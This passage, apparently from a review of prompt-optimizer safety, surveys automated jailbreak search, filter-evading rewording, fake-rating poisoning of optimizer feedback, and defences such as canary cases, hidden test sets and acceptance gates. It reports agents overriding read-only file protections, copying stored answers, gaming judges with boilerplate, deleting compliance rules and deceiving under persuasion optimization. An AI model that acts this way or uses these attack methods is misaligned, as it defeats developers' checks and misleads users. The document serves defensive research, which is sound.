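Franco's results also show that using the same judge to guide a search and grade its results can overstate the success rate. In a partial run of PAIR against Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed only 15.5% of the successes that the search's own scorer had flagged. The confirmed success rate was 7.7%, compared with about 49% by the scorer's count alone. In the TAP runs, the panel confirmed between 54% and 94% of the flagged answers. The panel reviewed only flagged answers, so the confirmed rates could also be somewhat too low if the scorer missed any successes.

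*REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports 100% success against all 36 of its targets, but the same judge guided the search and scored the results, and each search stopped as soon as the judge accepted an answer. *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 50 requests held out from development and allowed 10 queries to the target for each. Its attacks succeeded on 80% of the requests against Gemini 3.8 Flash, 92% against Claude Sonnet 5 and all of them against GPT-5.6 Sol. The system evolves whole attack programs, which goes well beyond what a developer's prompt optimizer does.

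OpenAI has trained a model to attack other models. According to *GPT-Red* (2026), this attacker substantially outperforms human red-teamers. Its attacks succeed up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on newer ones, which suggests that the newer models are harder to break.

Together these results make it likely that automated search can find guardrail bypasses in current models. But these projects all simulate an outsider who sends messages or plants text for a model to read. None optimizes a developer's system prompt, so it is unclear how far SIMBA or GEPA could raise a current model's danger score, as Shamsi and colleagues did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

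### Reach and incidence

Two things matter to someone who runs an optimizer: whether it can find a bypass when bypasses raise the score (reach), and how often it returns one when the score measures only an ordinary task (incidence).

Shamsi and colleagues provide good evidence that ordinary optimizers can raise a model's danger scores by changing only the system prompt. The optimizers had modest budgets, yet scores rose in all 12 combinations. The study's weaknesses cast much more doubt on the size of the increases and the ranking of the optimizers than on the basic finding. Developers therefore can't assume that a prompt is safe because it came from a standard tool, or because the model's weights did not change.

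The study's danger score of 0.792 came from a directed search, so it doesn't measure how often optimizers weaken refusals as a side effect. The study rewarded harm, used only harmful training requests, and started from a prompt that pressed the model to answer. The online shop's run would normally differ in all three respects, though it could still weaken refusals.

Perez and colleagues had already found that directed search provoked far more offensive replies than undirected search. When they had the red model list questions to ask someone, about 3.7% of half a million questions drew an offensive reply. After they trained it to provoke such replies, the rate exceeded 40%, and 78% of the questions contained the same word because the model had settled on one successful pattern. The higher rate would be a very poor estimate of how often ordinary questions cause offence, and the lower rate doesn't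 estimate incidence for prompt optimizers, because the questions behind it weren't selected to raise a score.

Zhao and colleagues ran one experiment that falls between the two cases, optimizing on harmful requests with a correctness score. They also studied attackers who corrupt the feedback of an otherwise benign run, where the attacker has a harmful aim but the developer does not.

To measure a side effect of optimization directly, Ahamed tuned an office agent on harmless tasks with DSPy and then tested whether it would obey malicious instructions planted in the material it read. The unoptimized agent resisted the harder of two attacks 80% of the time. Over three seeds, resistance averaged 73% after MIPROv2 or GEPA and 60% after BootstrapFewShot, which adds worked examples to the prompt.

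These differences are within the noise. Each test used five tasks and a single small model, GPT-4o mini, so one task was worth 20 percentage points. The original agent also completed none of its legitimate tasks, and an agent that can't do much may resist an attack only because it can't carry it out. The tests also involved planted instructions, and a prompt that makes an agent easier to hijack does not necessarily make it more willing to answer harmful requests.

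A proper measurement would repeat an ordinary optimization many times and test each final prompt on harmful requests not used in the search. This would take more runs than any of these experiments used. If 12 independent runs produced no bypass, the true bypass rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit below 5% would take about 60 runs without a bypass, and the result would apply only to the combination of task, score, models and optimizer tested.

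The most informative design would add a second set of runs that differed only in telling the optimizer model to look for bypasses. Biddulph and Carroll made this kind of comparison for reward hacks, running GEPA once with nearly default instructions and once with an explicit request for hacking strategies. For refusals, the comparison would show how close an ordinary run comes to finding the bypasses an optimizer can find when told to look for them.

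## Wordings that pass a rule or filter without obeying it

Suppose the online shop has a rule against promising unapproved refunds and a filter that blocks such promises, and the scoring function gives blocked replies a 0. After reading the blocked replies, the optimizer model can revise the prompt in two ways. It can have the assistant tell customers that their request is awaiting a decision, which obeys the rule but disappoints some of them. Or it can have the assistant imply the same promise in words the filter doesn't catch, which is policy-evading phrasing.

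An example with invented numbers shows when the second repair scores higher. Suppose a helpfulness judge gives the honest reply 0.7 and a reply that implies a refund 0.9, but any reply the filter blocks scores 0. The honest reply always passes. If a share p of the replies implying a refund pass, they average 0.9p, which exceeds 0.7 when p is above about 78%. The filter therefore has to catch at least about 22% of them to remove their advantage. If it catches the original wording every time but the new wording only one time in ten, the evasive prompt still scores higher, at 0.81.

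Whether a model obeys a restriction also depends on how it learns of it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) tested coding agents on tasks that were blocked by a read-only file. When the agents saw only the error message, they bypassed the file's protection in 87% to 94% of cases. The researchers then added a written rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still bypassed the protection in 13 of the same 100 cases. Much of the earlier behaviour apparently came from treating the restriction as a fault to repair. An optimizer model that sees a blocked reply with no explanation could make the same mistake.

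### A test for evasive rewording

Rewording output to get past a filter is often legitimate. If a filter blocks a shop's safety instructions for weedkiller because they mention poison, clearer wording corrects a false alarm. A reviewer can tell this from evasion by asking whether the rule's author would still object after seeing the whole output.

It helps to ask whether the rule's author would object to the old output as well as the new one. If the filter raised a false alarm, the author would object to neither. If the revision fixes a real violation, the author would object only to the old output. If the revision evades the filter, the author would object to both, and only the filter's result has changed. The reviewer needs the whole output because a reply can imply a refund over several sentences that look harmless one by one.

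Whether a workaround obeys a rule depends on what the rule is for. In one of the read-only cases, an agent left the protected file alone and made its change in another file it was allowed to edit. That would satisfy the rule's author if the aim was to preserve that one file, but not if it was to stop changes to the program's behaviour.

Rewording a harmless request to avoid a refusal can also change its meaning. *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark of harmless requests that image generators wrongly refuse, used Gemini 2.0 Flash to try to rephrase such requests without changing their meaning. Refusals fell somewhat, though Imagen-3 and FLUX1.1-Pro still refused more than 40%. Human raters found that the new prompts often lost the original meaning, so some of the drop in refusals may have come from asking for a different picture. The test used a single rewriting step with no search, so it can't show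 what an optimizer would do with repeated refusals as feedback.

### Rewriting rejected advertisements

A system from Tencent comes closer to searching for wordings that pass a filter. *R^3* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system rewrites the text of rejected video advertisements, using the platform's own violation detector to measure compliance. In one version, a model compares failed rewrites with successful ones, writes down what made the difference, and adds those lessons to later prompts. No model weights change, so this version works much like a prompt optimizer.

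The lessons raised the share of compliant advertisements from 77.05% to 84.84%, but the share that a judge found fluent and faithful to the original fell from 97.98% to 89.41%. The share that met both standards rose by less than a point, to 75.21%, so most of the gain against the detector was of little use to an advertiser. With the final system, which does train weights, 81.02% met both standards.

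It is harder to establish whether the rewritten advertisements obeyed the rules. Under the judge's rubric, a revision earns full marks if it replaces forbidden terms with permitted synonyms and preserves the marketing message. Such a revision may satisfy a rule about superlatives, which partly concerns vocabulary, but it would defeat the purpose of a rule against misleading exaggeration if the new words misled just as much. The results fit this distinction. Without the lessons, the rewriting model complied in 96.70% of cases under the superlatives rule but only 65.99% under the exaggeration rule. Compliance here means that the detector approved the rewrite, so an evasive rewrite that passes the detector also counts as compliant.

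### Rediscovering loopholes in regulations

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* offers more detailed evidence that optimization can satisfy the text of a rule while defeating its purpose. Liu and colleagues built 72 simulated regulations. They based 32 on real rules, removing the amendments that authorities or companies had made to close loopholes. In the airline simulation, for example, a traveller can book a cheaper connecting flight and leave at the layover. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those loopholes into fictional worlds.

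The prompt for the model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, contained the regulation, the model's role, the scoring criteria and a request to pursue a high score, but no instruction to look for loopholes. The model had no access to the missing amendments, the simulator's list of possible actions or the effects of those actions. It wrote plans in ordinary language, and Gemini 3 Flash translated them into actions and points. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the model's weights in favour of plans that scored well. After each successful exploit, Gemini wrote a patch to close it, and the program added the patch to the next prompt. Plans that violated a patch earned nothing.

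Each run produced 60 plans, some of which exploited no loophole. On the real regulations, the exploits that reinforcement learning found matched an average of 61.25% of the removed amendments (recall), and 90.85% of those exploits matched at least one amendment (precision). A judge model judged the matches and agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 pairs. The table compares reinforcement learning with three methods that left the weights unchanged.

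| Method | Recall, real rules | Precision, real rules | Recall, planted loopholes | Recall, fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 plans in a single pass | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting with patches | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search over plans | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

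Reinforcement learning did best on the real regulations, but the untrained model found more than half of the loopholes just by writing 60 plans. The second result may matter more to a developer who never trains weights. Reinforcement learning lost its lead on the planted loopholes and in the fictional worlds.

The often-cited 25-fold gap is in points scored in one simulation of social-media engagement, not in loopholes found. Repeated prompting scored at most 720 points in that simulation, and reinforcement learning scored about 25 times as many. Across the real regulations, reinforcement learning had about 1.4 times the recall of repeated prompting, the weakest alternative.

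None of these alternatives was used as a prompt optimizer. The evolutionary method, EvoPrompt, normally evolves prompts, but Liu and colleagues used it to evolve the plans. GEPA uses a model to read transcripts and rewrite standing instructions. None of the alternatives did this, so the comparison doesn't show how GEPA would have performed.

Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 on five regulations. In the simulations of pharmaceutical patents and credit cards, later plans kept the underlying exploit but adapted to the language of the patches, much as an optimized prompt might imitate a judge's vocabulary. Many patches banned a visible way of earning points but left the underlying mechanism intact. The patches still had some effect, since the best scores usually came early and no plan passed in the final round on four of the five regulations.

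Other safeguards did little. Multiplying the scoring penalties by 20 delayed the first successful exploit but had limited effect on how many the model eventually found. The penalties applied to outcomes such as account suspension, so a plan that avoided suspension would avoid that penalty, whatever its purpose. The model often refused a blunt request to hack the system, but almost never when the same task was described as earning a high score. When asked to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% as exploitative.

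### Feedback loops without training

Repeated feedback can lead a model past a constraint even if its weights never change. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. When a model revised its social-media posts for engagement, with earlier posts in view, the posts became more engaging but also more toxic. Agents sometimes responded to error messages from their tools by breaking constraints, such as moving money without authorization when an account balance was too low. A prompt optimizer runs a similar loop, but saves the result in a prompt that the developer may use for months.

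Later work found related behaviour in other settings. In *Specification Self-Correction* (2025), models exploited flaws in the instructions for creative writing and coding tasks 50% to 70% of the time. Having the model revise the instructions after its first attempt typically reduced the flaw by more than 90%, which suggests a model can often repair a loophole it has just used. *COBALT* (2026) gave recent models incorrect test results for their code. The models could not alter the tests, but they often changed their code to fit the faulty feedback. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a customer-service agent that drew on memories of past successes and offered refunds customers had not requested.

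### Copy that pleases an audience

Optimizing advertisements, campaign messages and social-media posts can produce misleading wording for a different reason. The score comes from the audience's response, and a false claim can raise that score too.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained the weights of two small open models on the preferences of simulated customers, voters and social-media users. On social media, the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. This is the paper's headline result, reported as a 188.6% increase alongside a 7.5% gain in engagement. Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under the same training method. Most other measures of harmful content rose, although the models were explicitly told to stay truthful. In sales, Llama's rate of misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, a small change that the paper also reports as a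 14% increase.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) also trained weights and found a much larger effect in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. Their models played prosecutors in historical trials and earned reward for moving a simulated juror towards conviction. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six when the juror was sceptical.

In the same study, Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 arguments that the models produced under various prompts, some of which prescribed a persuasive strategy. The strategies most strongly associated with success included misrepresentation, false information and pressure to change one's belief, but also some honest ones, such as logical argument. A prompt search using the same score could therefore produce prompts that use either kind. Combining guidance on acceptable strategies with penalties for unacceptable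 ones gave the best compromise between persuasion and honesty.

Even a hand-written prompt can shift a model towards unsupported claims. In *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026), an instruction to sell made a model offer customers a next step more often, but also make commitments it had no basis for.

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had models compete for contracts and then rewrite their own instructions after one session. Without any suggestion to deceive, all six models won more often after the rewrite, and the share of their turns that were deceptive rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48% and its share of deceptive turns from 64% to 78%. Even before the rewrite, every model had said something false in at least 84% of sessions. GPT-4o both chose the winners and identified the deception, so its preferences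 and errors affected both results.

When guided towards honesty, Gemini and Kimi deceived in fewer turns than under neutral guidance but made more deceptive claims per session (over five, compared with about 3.7).

### Evidence from prompt optimizers themselves

Three of the studies on these questions used actual prompt optimizers, and none of the three was designed to test whether an optimizer would find wording that gets past a filter. In *TextBO*, Kang and Yoganarasimhan (2025) used several optimizers, including GEPA, to improve image prompts for advertisements in eight scenarios, scoring the images by their appeal to simulated consumers. This shows that developers can already optimize advertising prompts for a simulated audience, but an appealing image can still violate an advertising policy.

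*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence against a general drift towards deception. The researchers evolved prompts for debaters whose only goal was to convince a judge, starting with seven styles, one of which was deception. In an example run of 20 generations, rational argument led for most of the run, and deception overtook it only in the last two generations. In another run, the prompts that won more debates also helped the judge choose the correct answer more often (r = 0.892). However, each debater faced an opponent who had access to the same source text and could challenge a false claim, while the shop's customers have no such help.

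*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) reports the clearest case of an unrequested shortcut. In the paper's game, an agent can check which of its partner's options is unsafe and then post a warning. GEPA optimized a score that rewarded team success and subtracted a small penalty for each check. With the model Muse Spark 1.1, success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while use of the safety check fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The optimized prompt relied on a pattern in the game: the unsafe option was always the one with the highest visible value. Malenfant then changed this pattern in two different ways, and success fell to 12.5% with one change and 0% with the other.

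The prompt contained no evasive wording and broke no rule, because the game didn't require agents to make the check. But a developer who expected the agents to keep checking would object to the result, and couldn't tell from the success rate during optimization that they had stopped.

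## Setting up an optimization run that does not reward bypasses

Before a search begins, the developer determines much of what it can exploit by deciding where to store the answers, how to read the outputs and which checks a new prompt must pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* gives the most detailed account of such decisions going wrong. In it, Wahi describes months of running prompt optimizers in production on ten suites, or sets of test cases with reference answers. Nine suites involved reviewing contracts and other legal documents, and one involved rating code quality. Wahi catalogued eleven kinds of failure and built a system called PROCTOR to contain them.

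The account is one engineer's field report, so it is better evidence that these failures happen than of how often they do. The suites had between 9 and 100 cases, mostly under 20, and in the smallest, one case changed the pass rate by more than ten points. Each figure comes from one run, although repeating an unchanged suite typically changed the result by at most one case. All the models belonged to one proprietary family. Human experts rated only 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model tuned to match them rated the other 39. The account also doesn't compare runs with and without PROCTOR, so the benefit of its safeguards is unknown.

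### Unreadable replies

In an early prototype, the optimizer got a better score by replacing the most important part of the prompt, the entire scoring rubric, with a placeholder. The executor in this case was a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and the optimizer's goal was to bring those ratings closer to the reference ratings. Without the rubric, the executor returned prose with no ratings, and the program that read the replies filled in a 3 for each missing rating. The mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the selection step promoted the new prompt.

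Rating everything 3 can produce a lower error than real ratings because 3 is never far off. Suppose experts rate four directories 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a judge rates them 4, 4, 2 and 5. The judge's mean error is 1.25, but rating every directory 3 would give a mean error of 0.5.

The remedy is to give an unreadable reply the worst possible score. On a five-point scale, the worst possible error for any directory is at least 2, so a prompt that produced nothing readable would have had a mean error of at least 2 and lost easily. It also helps to count unreadable replies separately from wrong ones, because scoring can also wrongly penalize a good prompt. In a case Wahi saw, a revised prompt asked for a list, but the scoring script required a single record. The executor's answers were correct, but the script crashed on them, which could leave a good prompt with a pass rate of zero.

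An optimization run also needs a rule for missing replies. *Enmo Safety* (Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically revises the safety instructions and filters around a model. When a platform error lost one of the new version's replies, the program compared one unsafe reply in 89 with one in 90 and rejected the new version as less safe. Khan and colleagues changed the program to compare only requests that both versions had answered. This works for random errors, but it could hide a problem if a safety filter had blocked the missing replies. Khan and colleagues count those blocks as refusals and report them separately.

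### Access to the answers

In Wahi's early runs, executors had file tools and worked in folders that still contained the results of earlier evaluations. An executor that found its task ambiguous would list the folder, find the expected answer in the old results and copy it. The pass rate on a suite of 47 contract cases fell from 100% to 68.1% after the tools and old results were removed. Five other suites also fell from 100%, to between 35.3% and 88.9%.

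Copying may not explain the whole gap, because the clean runs also removed tools that the prompts relied on. In one tool-free test, four cases timed out because the prompt required the executor to read a reference file first. The optimizer model added an instruction lower down to skip the file, which fixed two of the four. Moving the new instruction above the old one and adding that it took priority fixed all four. Wording and position changed together, so it's unclear which mattered more. Still, anyone who appends a safety rule to a long prompt should test whether an earlier instruction overrides it.

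An optimization run that can edit code may also try to get at the test answers. In *CoHARL* (2026), a model proposes changes to the program that runs an agent, and a gate checks each proposal for attempts to expose hidden tests. In one search, all six proposals over six rounds contained such an attempt, and the gate rejected them all. Six proposals from one search don't establish a general rate, but they show that an instruction not to look at the tests is poor protection.

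Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, recommend keeping the agent and the answers in separate privilege domains, so that the agent has no permission to read the answers. They also suggest telling an agent to cheat, giving it a budget, such as $10,000, and treating the evaluation as reasonably secure if the agent fails. The budget should exceed the cost of solving the tasks honestly.

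For the online shop, this means the assistant receives a customer's question and the tools it would have in production, while a separate program stores the reference replies and computes the score. The optimizer model is harder to isolate because it needs feedback on why replies failed, and the judge's written comments may contain the correct answer. The developer can accept this for training tasks and withhold all comments on the other tasks.

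### Canary cases

Wahi discovered the copying by accident. One case in the contract suite had a faulty reference answer, which required the executor to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No honest analysis of the contract leads to that answer, but the runs that scored 100% gave it. PROCTOR now includes such cases on purpose, called canary cases after the canary tokens that security teams plant where no legitimate user has a reason to look.

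A canary case looks like any other test case, but its stored answer is one that correct reasoning can't produce. The shop could invent a question about a late parcel and store a reference reply containing a random code that appears nowhere in the question. If the code turns up in the assistant's reply, the assistant has almost certainly had access to the stored answer. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend such random values. A random code has an advantage over Wahi's full stop because a program can search for the exact code, whereas a lenient judge might pass a reply that never mentions the full stop.

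In PROCTOR, a perfect score on a suite with a canary triggers an audit before anyone trusts the result. Auditing whenever the canary passes would be safer, since an executor that copied most answers and got one wrong would score just under 100%. In a later framework paper, Wahi adds that a canary pass warrants investigation but doesn't prove cheating, because a badly written case or an unrelated bug can also cause one. Wahi also advises reporting canaries separately from the quality score, which would otherwise reward a wrong answer. Canaries should also stay out of the training tasks, because an optimizer model that read the "failed" canary would try to fix it and might write the canary's absurd requirement into the prompt.

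A canary detects leaked answers even if the developer doesn't know how they leaked. It doesn't detect an executor that flatters the judge or refuses less often, and a selective enough exploit could avoid it.

### The judge and the labels

In another of Wahi's suites, the keyword-sensitive judge scored how well the executor's explanations agreed with reference explanations. The optimizer had the executor begin every explanation with boilerplate full of terms the judge favoured. Agreement rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while precision in finding defects did not change.

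The second measurement showed that the first was misleading. Before a run, a developer can choose at least one measure of quality that the judge's preferences in wording can't affect, and keep it out of the score. The shop might have a program check whether each reply gives the correct delivery date. If the judge's ratings rise sharply and the number of correct dates doesn't, someone should read the replies.

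Improving the judge, the more obvious remedy, achieved little here. Over four rounds, Wahi tightened the code judge's definitions, capped the ratings for known defects and asked for step-by-step verification, but none of this improved the judge's exact agreement with the reference ratings. Wahi then had the judge write its reasons before its rating, and agreement rose from 23 of the 54 directories to 28. The original judge had matched the reference on 25, so the net gain from all the changes was three directories. Reordering the output is worth trying because it takes almost no effort, but the evidence that it helps is weak.

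The judge's prompt also overfitted. Its verdicts matched the reference on 12 of the 15 directories used for tuning and 28 of all 54, so they matched on 16 of the other 39. Some of the drop could come from the labels, since a model supplied most of them.

Faulty labels did the most damage to a guardrail. A program that turned reviewers' feedback into reference answers marked a contract clause as compliant whenever a particular piece of text was missing from the record. It marked one agreement as compliant even though the agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses and the reviewer's comment described the violation. The executor lost points for correctly flagging the missing clauses. The optimizer then raised the executor's score by removing the tax-compliance rules from the prompt, which made the executor worse at its job.

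As with the missing ratings, the mistake was a default that hid a gap in the data. An import program should set aside records it can't interpret, and a person should check the reference answers behind any revision that deletes a rule. The developer can also list the rules that must stay in the prompt and have a program confirm that they are still there. None of the mechanical checks Wahi describes tests specifically for deleted compliance rules.

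### Who may propose, approve and apply a change

PROCTOR divides a prompt optimizer's work among four roles so that no model can both propose and apply a change.

| Role | What it receives | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | All cases and results | Run tests, enforce checks, apply or undo changes |
| Critic | The prompt and failed training cases | Explain the failures, without suggesting wording |
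| Optimizer | The Critic's explanation | Draft a small change |
| Teacher | The draft and the failures it should fix | Approve or reject the draft |

The Critic, Optimizer and Teacher have no tools and start each round with no memory of the last. Wahi separated the Critic from the Optimizer because a single model doing both jobs tends to invent a diagnosis that justifies the edit it was going to make anyway.

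Before the Teacher sees a draft, the Orchestrator runs four mechanical checks. It rejects a draft that adds more than one example, or that makes more than two edits to the instructions (five if the Critic has called for restructuring). It also rejects any instruction for the executor to open files, browse, run commands or call outside services. Finally, it applies the change provisionally to confirm that the prompt still parses and specifies the same output format. The Teacher can't overrule any of them. This order matters because the Teacher is a language model reading text that another model wrote to get its approval.

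PROCTOR's checks logged 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds. Wahi counts each as a bad prompt that never got through, but the individual entries make the list less impressive. Two drafts broke the one-example limit, though the Optimizer's instructions allowed three. Another entry is the deleted rubric, which Wahi says passed the automated selection and was stopped only by a human. Three drafts told the executor to use tools, and one entry is the canary.

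The remaining six cases are the most informative. In each, the draft passed the mechanical checks and the Teacher approved it, but the pass rate then fell, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. Evidently, a model can't reliably predict a prompt's effect by reading it.

In the one run with complete token records, the three advisory models used about 15,000 tokens and the test suite used about 45 million. Because testing uses so many more tokens, it makes sense to run the mechanical checks first, then the reviewer, then the task suite, and to run safety probes only on drafts that pass all three.

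A rejected draft goes back to the Optimizer with the reason, up to three times. This is harmless when the reason is a formatting error, but Wahi concedes that a draft accepted on the third attempt may be better only at getting the Teacher's approval. The risk is greater for a safety failure, because explaining why the draft failed helps the search find wording that barely passes. The simplest precaution is to discard drafts that fail a safety test without telling the Optimizer why.

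### Cases the optimizer never sees

PROCTOR also sets aside about a fifth of each suite as hidden cases. It splits each suite once, with the same ratio of passes to failures in both parts, and does not change the split during a run. The three advisory models receive only the training cases. After each round, the Orchestrator receives the pass rate on the hidden cases but not the individual failures, and it raises a warning if the training pass rate has risen while the hidden pass rate has not.

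On the 100-case suite, one round of optimization raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones. Wahi considers this the only result in the report that supports a claim about generalization. That support is weaker than it looks, because the 10.5-point gain is two cases and rerunning an unchanged suite can change the result by one case. The other hidden sets had between four and eight cases, and suites with fewer than 20 cases had no hidden set.

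GEPA uses validation scores to choose the winning prompt, so a developer who splits the data only into training and validation sets has no hidden cases and needs a third set. Even a pass rate alone leaks information if the developer keeps using it to select prompts or decide when to stop, so Wahi's framework paper recommends a final set that nobody uses until the end.

When the executor writes code, hidden tests can also help identify reward hacks. *EvilGenie* (2025) withholds 30% of the tests for each task, up to ten, and sends a solution for human review if it passes every visible test but fails a hidden one. Hidden tests miss some hacks because agents often combine a shortcut with a partly genuine solution. When a judge grades the hidden cases, the boilerplate that raised agreement to 80.0% would probably work on the same judge again, so a hidden set needs an independent grader as well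 as new questions.

### The acceptance rule and its missing condition

Let S be the current prompt, p a proposed change, and S + p the prompt after the change. PROCTOR tries the change only if

M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1

where M is 1 if every mechanical check passes and T is 1 if the Teacher approves. After rerunning the training cases, it keeps the change only if

R(S + p) ≥ R(S)

where R is the pass rate.

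This rule would accept prompt B from the earlier 200-task example, which discouraged refusals in general. B could differ from the original by one sentence, with no new examples, no mention of tools and no change of format, so it would pass the mechanical checks. The Teacher grades whether a change generalizes, fits the prompt's structure, is concise and can be carried out, and a short instruction against refusing does well on all four. B also raises the pass rate from 70% to 82%. However, it complied with 14% of the harmful probes, which the rule does not measure.

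The missing condition compares each candidate with the original prompt, S₀, on requests outside the optimization:

H(S + p) ≤ H(S₀) + ε and F(S + p) ≤ F(S₀) + δ

H is harmful compliance on the probe set, F is the over-refusal rate on harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones, and ε and δ are small tolerances. The limit on F keeps the search from meeting the limit on H by refusing anything delicate. Suppose the original complied with 2% of the harmful probes and ε is one percentage point. Prompt A passes at 2%, and prompt C, which loosened only the mistaken refusals, passes at 3%. Prompt B fails by a wide margin.

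The comparison has to be with the original prompt. Otherwise small increases in harmful compliance could add up over a long run, just as small edits can under a cap.

Khan and colleagues built a gate much like this one. It rejects an update that increases unsafe replies or raises refusals of harmless requests by more than two points, and it requires an improvement on at least one of these measures. They ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the executor. Of eleven distinct proposals, a mechanical check stopped five, four of them for language that weakened safety. The gate rejected four more, two of which would have increased unsafe replies. It accepted the remaining two, which both addressed over-refusal on tasks involving tools.

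Those two still seem to have done harm on other requests. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests in a separate test. The starting instructions were written by hand.

| Model | No added instructions | Starting instructions | After optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.3% | 5.3% | 10.7% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but the increase on GPT-5.3-Codex appeared in every benchmark of harmful requests. That model had refused none of the harmless requests to begin with, so instructions to refuse less could not improve its results on them. On Haiku, much of the harm was political misinformation, a category that had produced no failures in the cases the optimizer learned from. Khan and colleagues concluded that instructions against over-refusal act as permissions. A developer should therefore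 repeat the safety test on every executor that will use the prompt and cover every category of harm that matters.

Conditional permissions can also increase harmful completions. When a keyword screen found nothing, a later version told the model that no sign of harm had been detected and to complete the task. When the researchers disguised the spelling of harmful requests, the screen missed them and the model received this reassurance. Compared with no added instructions, completion of harmful tool tasks rose from 0% to 16% on Claude Haiku 5.5 and from 12% to 28% on MAI Code 1.1 Flash. Each rate comes from 25 tasks. Rewording the instruction to remove the reassurance lowered the rates to 0% and 8%, respectively, but increased refusals of harmless tasks.

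A gate based on a few dozen probes will wrongly accept some candidates and wrongly reject others. Khan and colleagues later rejected a candidate because of one extra unsafe reply from Haiku. In a test on fresh requests, that candidate produced no unsafe replies on GPT-5.3-Codex, while the version they had kept produced them 1.9% of the time. The tolerance and the size of the probe set therefore have to be chosen together.

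It is unclear how often an ordinary search would need this gate. *Masked Erosion* (2026) ran GEPA three times on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. The score counted only task success, and nothing checked safety. A judge flagged 17 rewrites for weakening safeguards on logins and credentials, but when the researchers read them, they found that only two did. GEPA kept neither. This result is encouraging, and the setup is closer to a developer's situation than a search for jailbreaks is. But with only three runs, the true share of runs that keep a weakened safeguard could be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The judge also rated every safeguard as intact in two final prompts that the paper describes as harmful, which is another reason to test behaviour as well as text.

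### Poisoned feedback and poisoned requests

Besides the search itself, the developer has to guard against strangers. They could influence the training tasks, which are messages from the shop's customers, or the scores, if those come from an outside service. Zhao and colleagues compared these two routes in October 2025. They used TextGrad to optimize a one-line system prompt for 50 steps per run, with GPT-4.1 as both executor and optimizer model. They took 100 requests for training and 300 for testing from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests.

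The table shows the share of harmful test requests that succeeded under the starting prompt and under the worst prompt at any later step.

| Training requests and feedback | Start | Worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, helpfulness score | 7% | 5% |
| Harmful requests, correctness score | 8% | 27% |
| Harmful requests, harm score in place of helpfulness | 7% | 54% |
| Harmful requests with fake ratings, helpfulness score | 7% | 30% |
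| The same, with the limits of each request marked | 7% | 15% |

When the optimizer model received the helpfulness score and no fake ratings, even the worst prompt was safer than the starting one, because the model responded to the first batch of harmful requests by adding safety instructions. Corrupted feedback was far more effective than harmful requests alone. When the researchers secretly replaced the helpfulness score with a harm score, attack success rose by 48 percentage points, even though the optimizer model still had instructions to maximize helpfulness. Zhao and colleagues later repeated this attack with GPT-5.1 in both roles, and success rose from about 1% to 24%.

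The fake-rating attack works without access to the scoring service. The attacker adds text that looks like a score to each request, with high scores on requests likely to draw a harmful answer and low scores on the rest. The optimizer model reads the request and the real score together and can mistake the fake score for the real one. With a correctness score, this attack reached 56%, slightly more than an attack that controlled the feedback directly.

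A more realistic version mixed 10% poisoned requests with 90% mostly harmless ones, and the worst prompt reached 18%, up from 8%. Zhao and colleagues compare this with the first row of the table, where all the requests were harmful and none had fake ratings. Because the mixture of requests also changed, the fake ratings may not account for the whole difference. A run with the same mixture and no fake ratings would have shown how much the ratings contributed.

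The proposed defence is to mark where each request begins and ends before the optimizer model reads it, so that a fake rating inside the request looks like part of the customer's message. This cut the increase in attack success from 23 points to 7 and did not lower the helpfulness score. It adds little overhead, so it can be used in any run whose training tasks come from the public. But attack success still rose from 7% to 15%, and the experiments did not include an attacker who knows the markers and imitates them.

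Marking the requests also can't help if the score itself is false. Zhao and colleagues suggest scoring replies with several independent measures and investigating large disagreements, though they did not test this. The shop could run its own scorer on a sample of replies and compare its scores with the outside service's.

These figures all come from single runs, and a developer would not necessarily deploy the worst of the 50 prompts. Taking the maximum also exaggerates small increases, since one of 50 noisy measurements is likely to come out high. This effect could explain part of the 7-point increase that remained under the defence, but hardly a 48-point increase.

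## Reading and cleaning the optimized prompt

Before deciding whether to deploy an optimized prompt, a reviewer can read it and delete any instructions that raise the score in an undesirable way. To measure how well this works, Biddulph and Carroll built three tasks with known loopholes, optimized prompts on them, and checked whether the prompts described the exploits and whether editing the prompts removed the exploits.

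### Three tasks with planted loopholes

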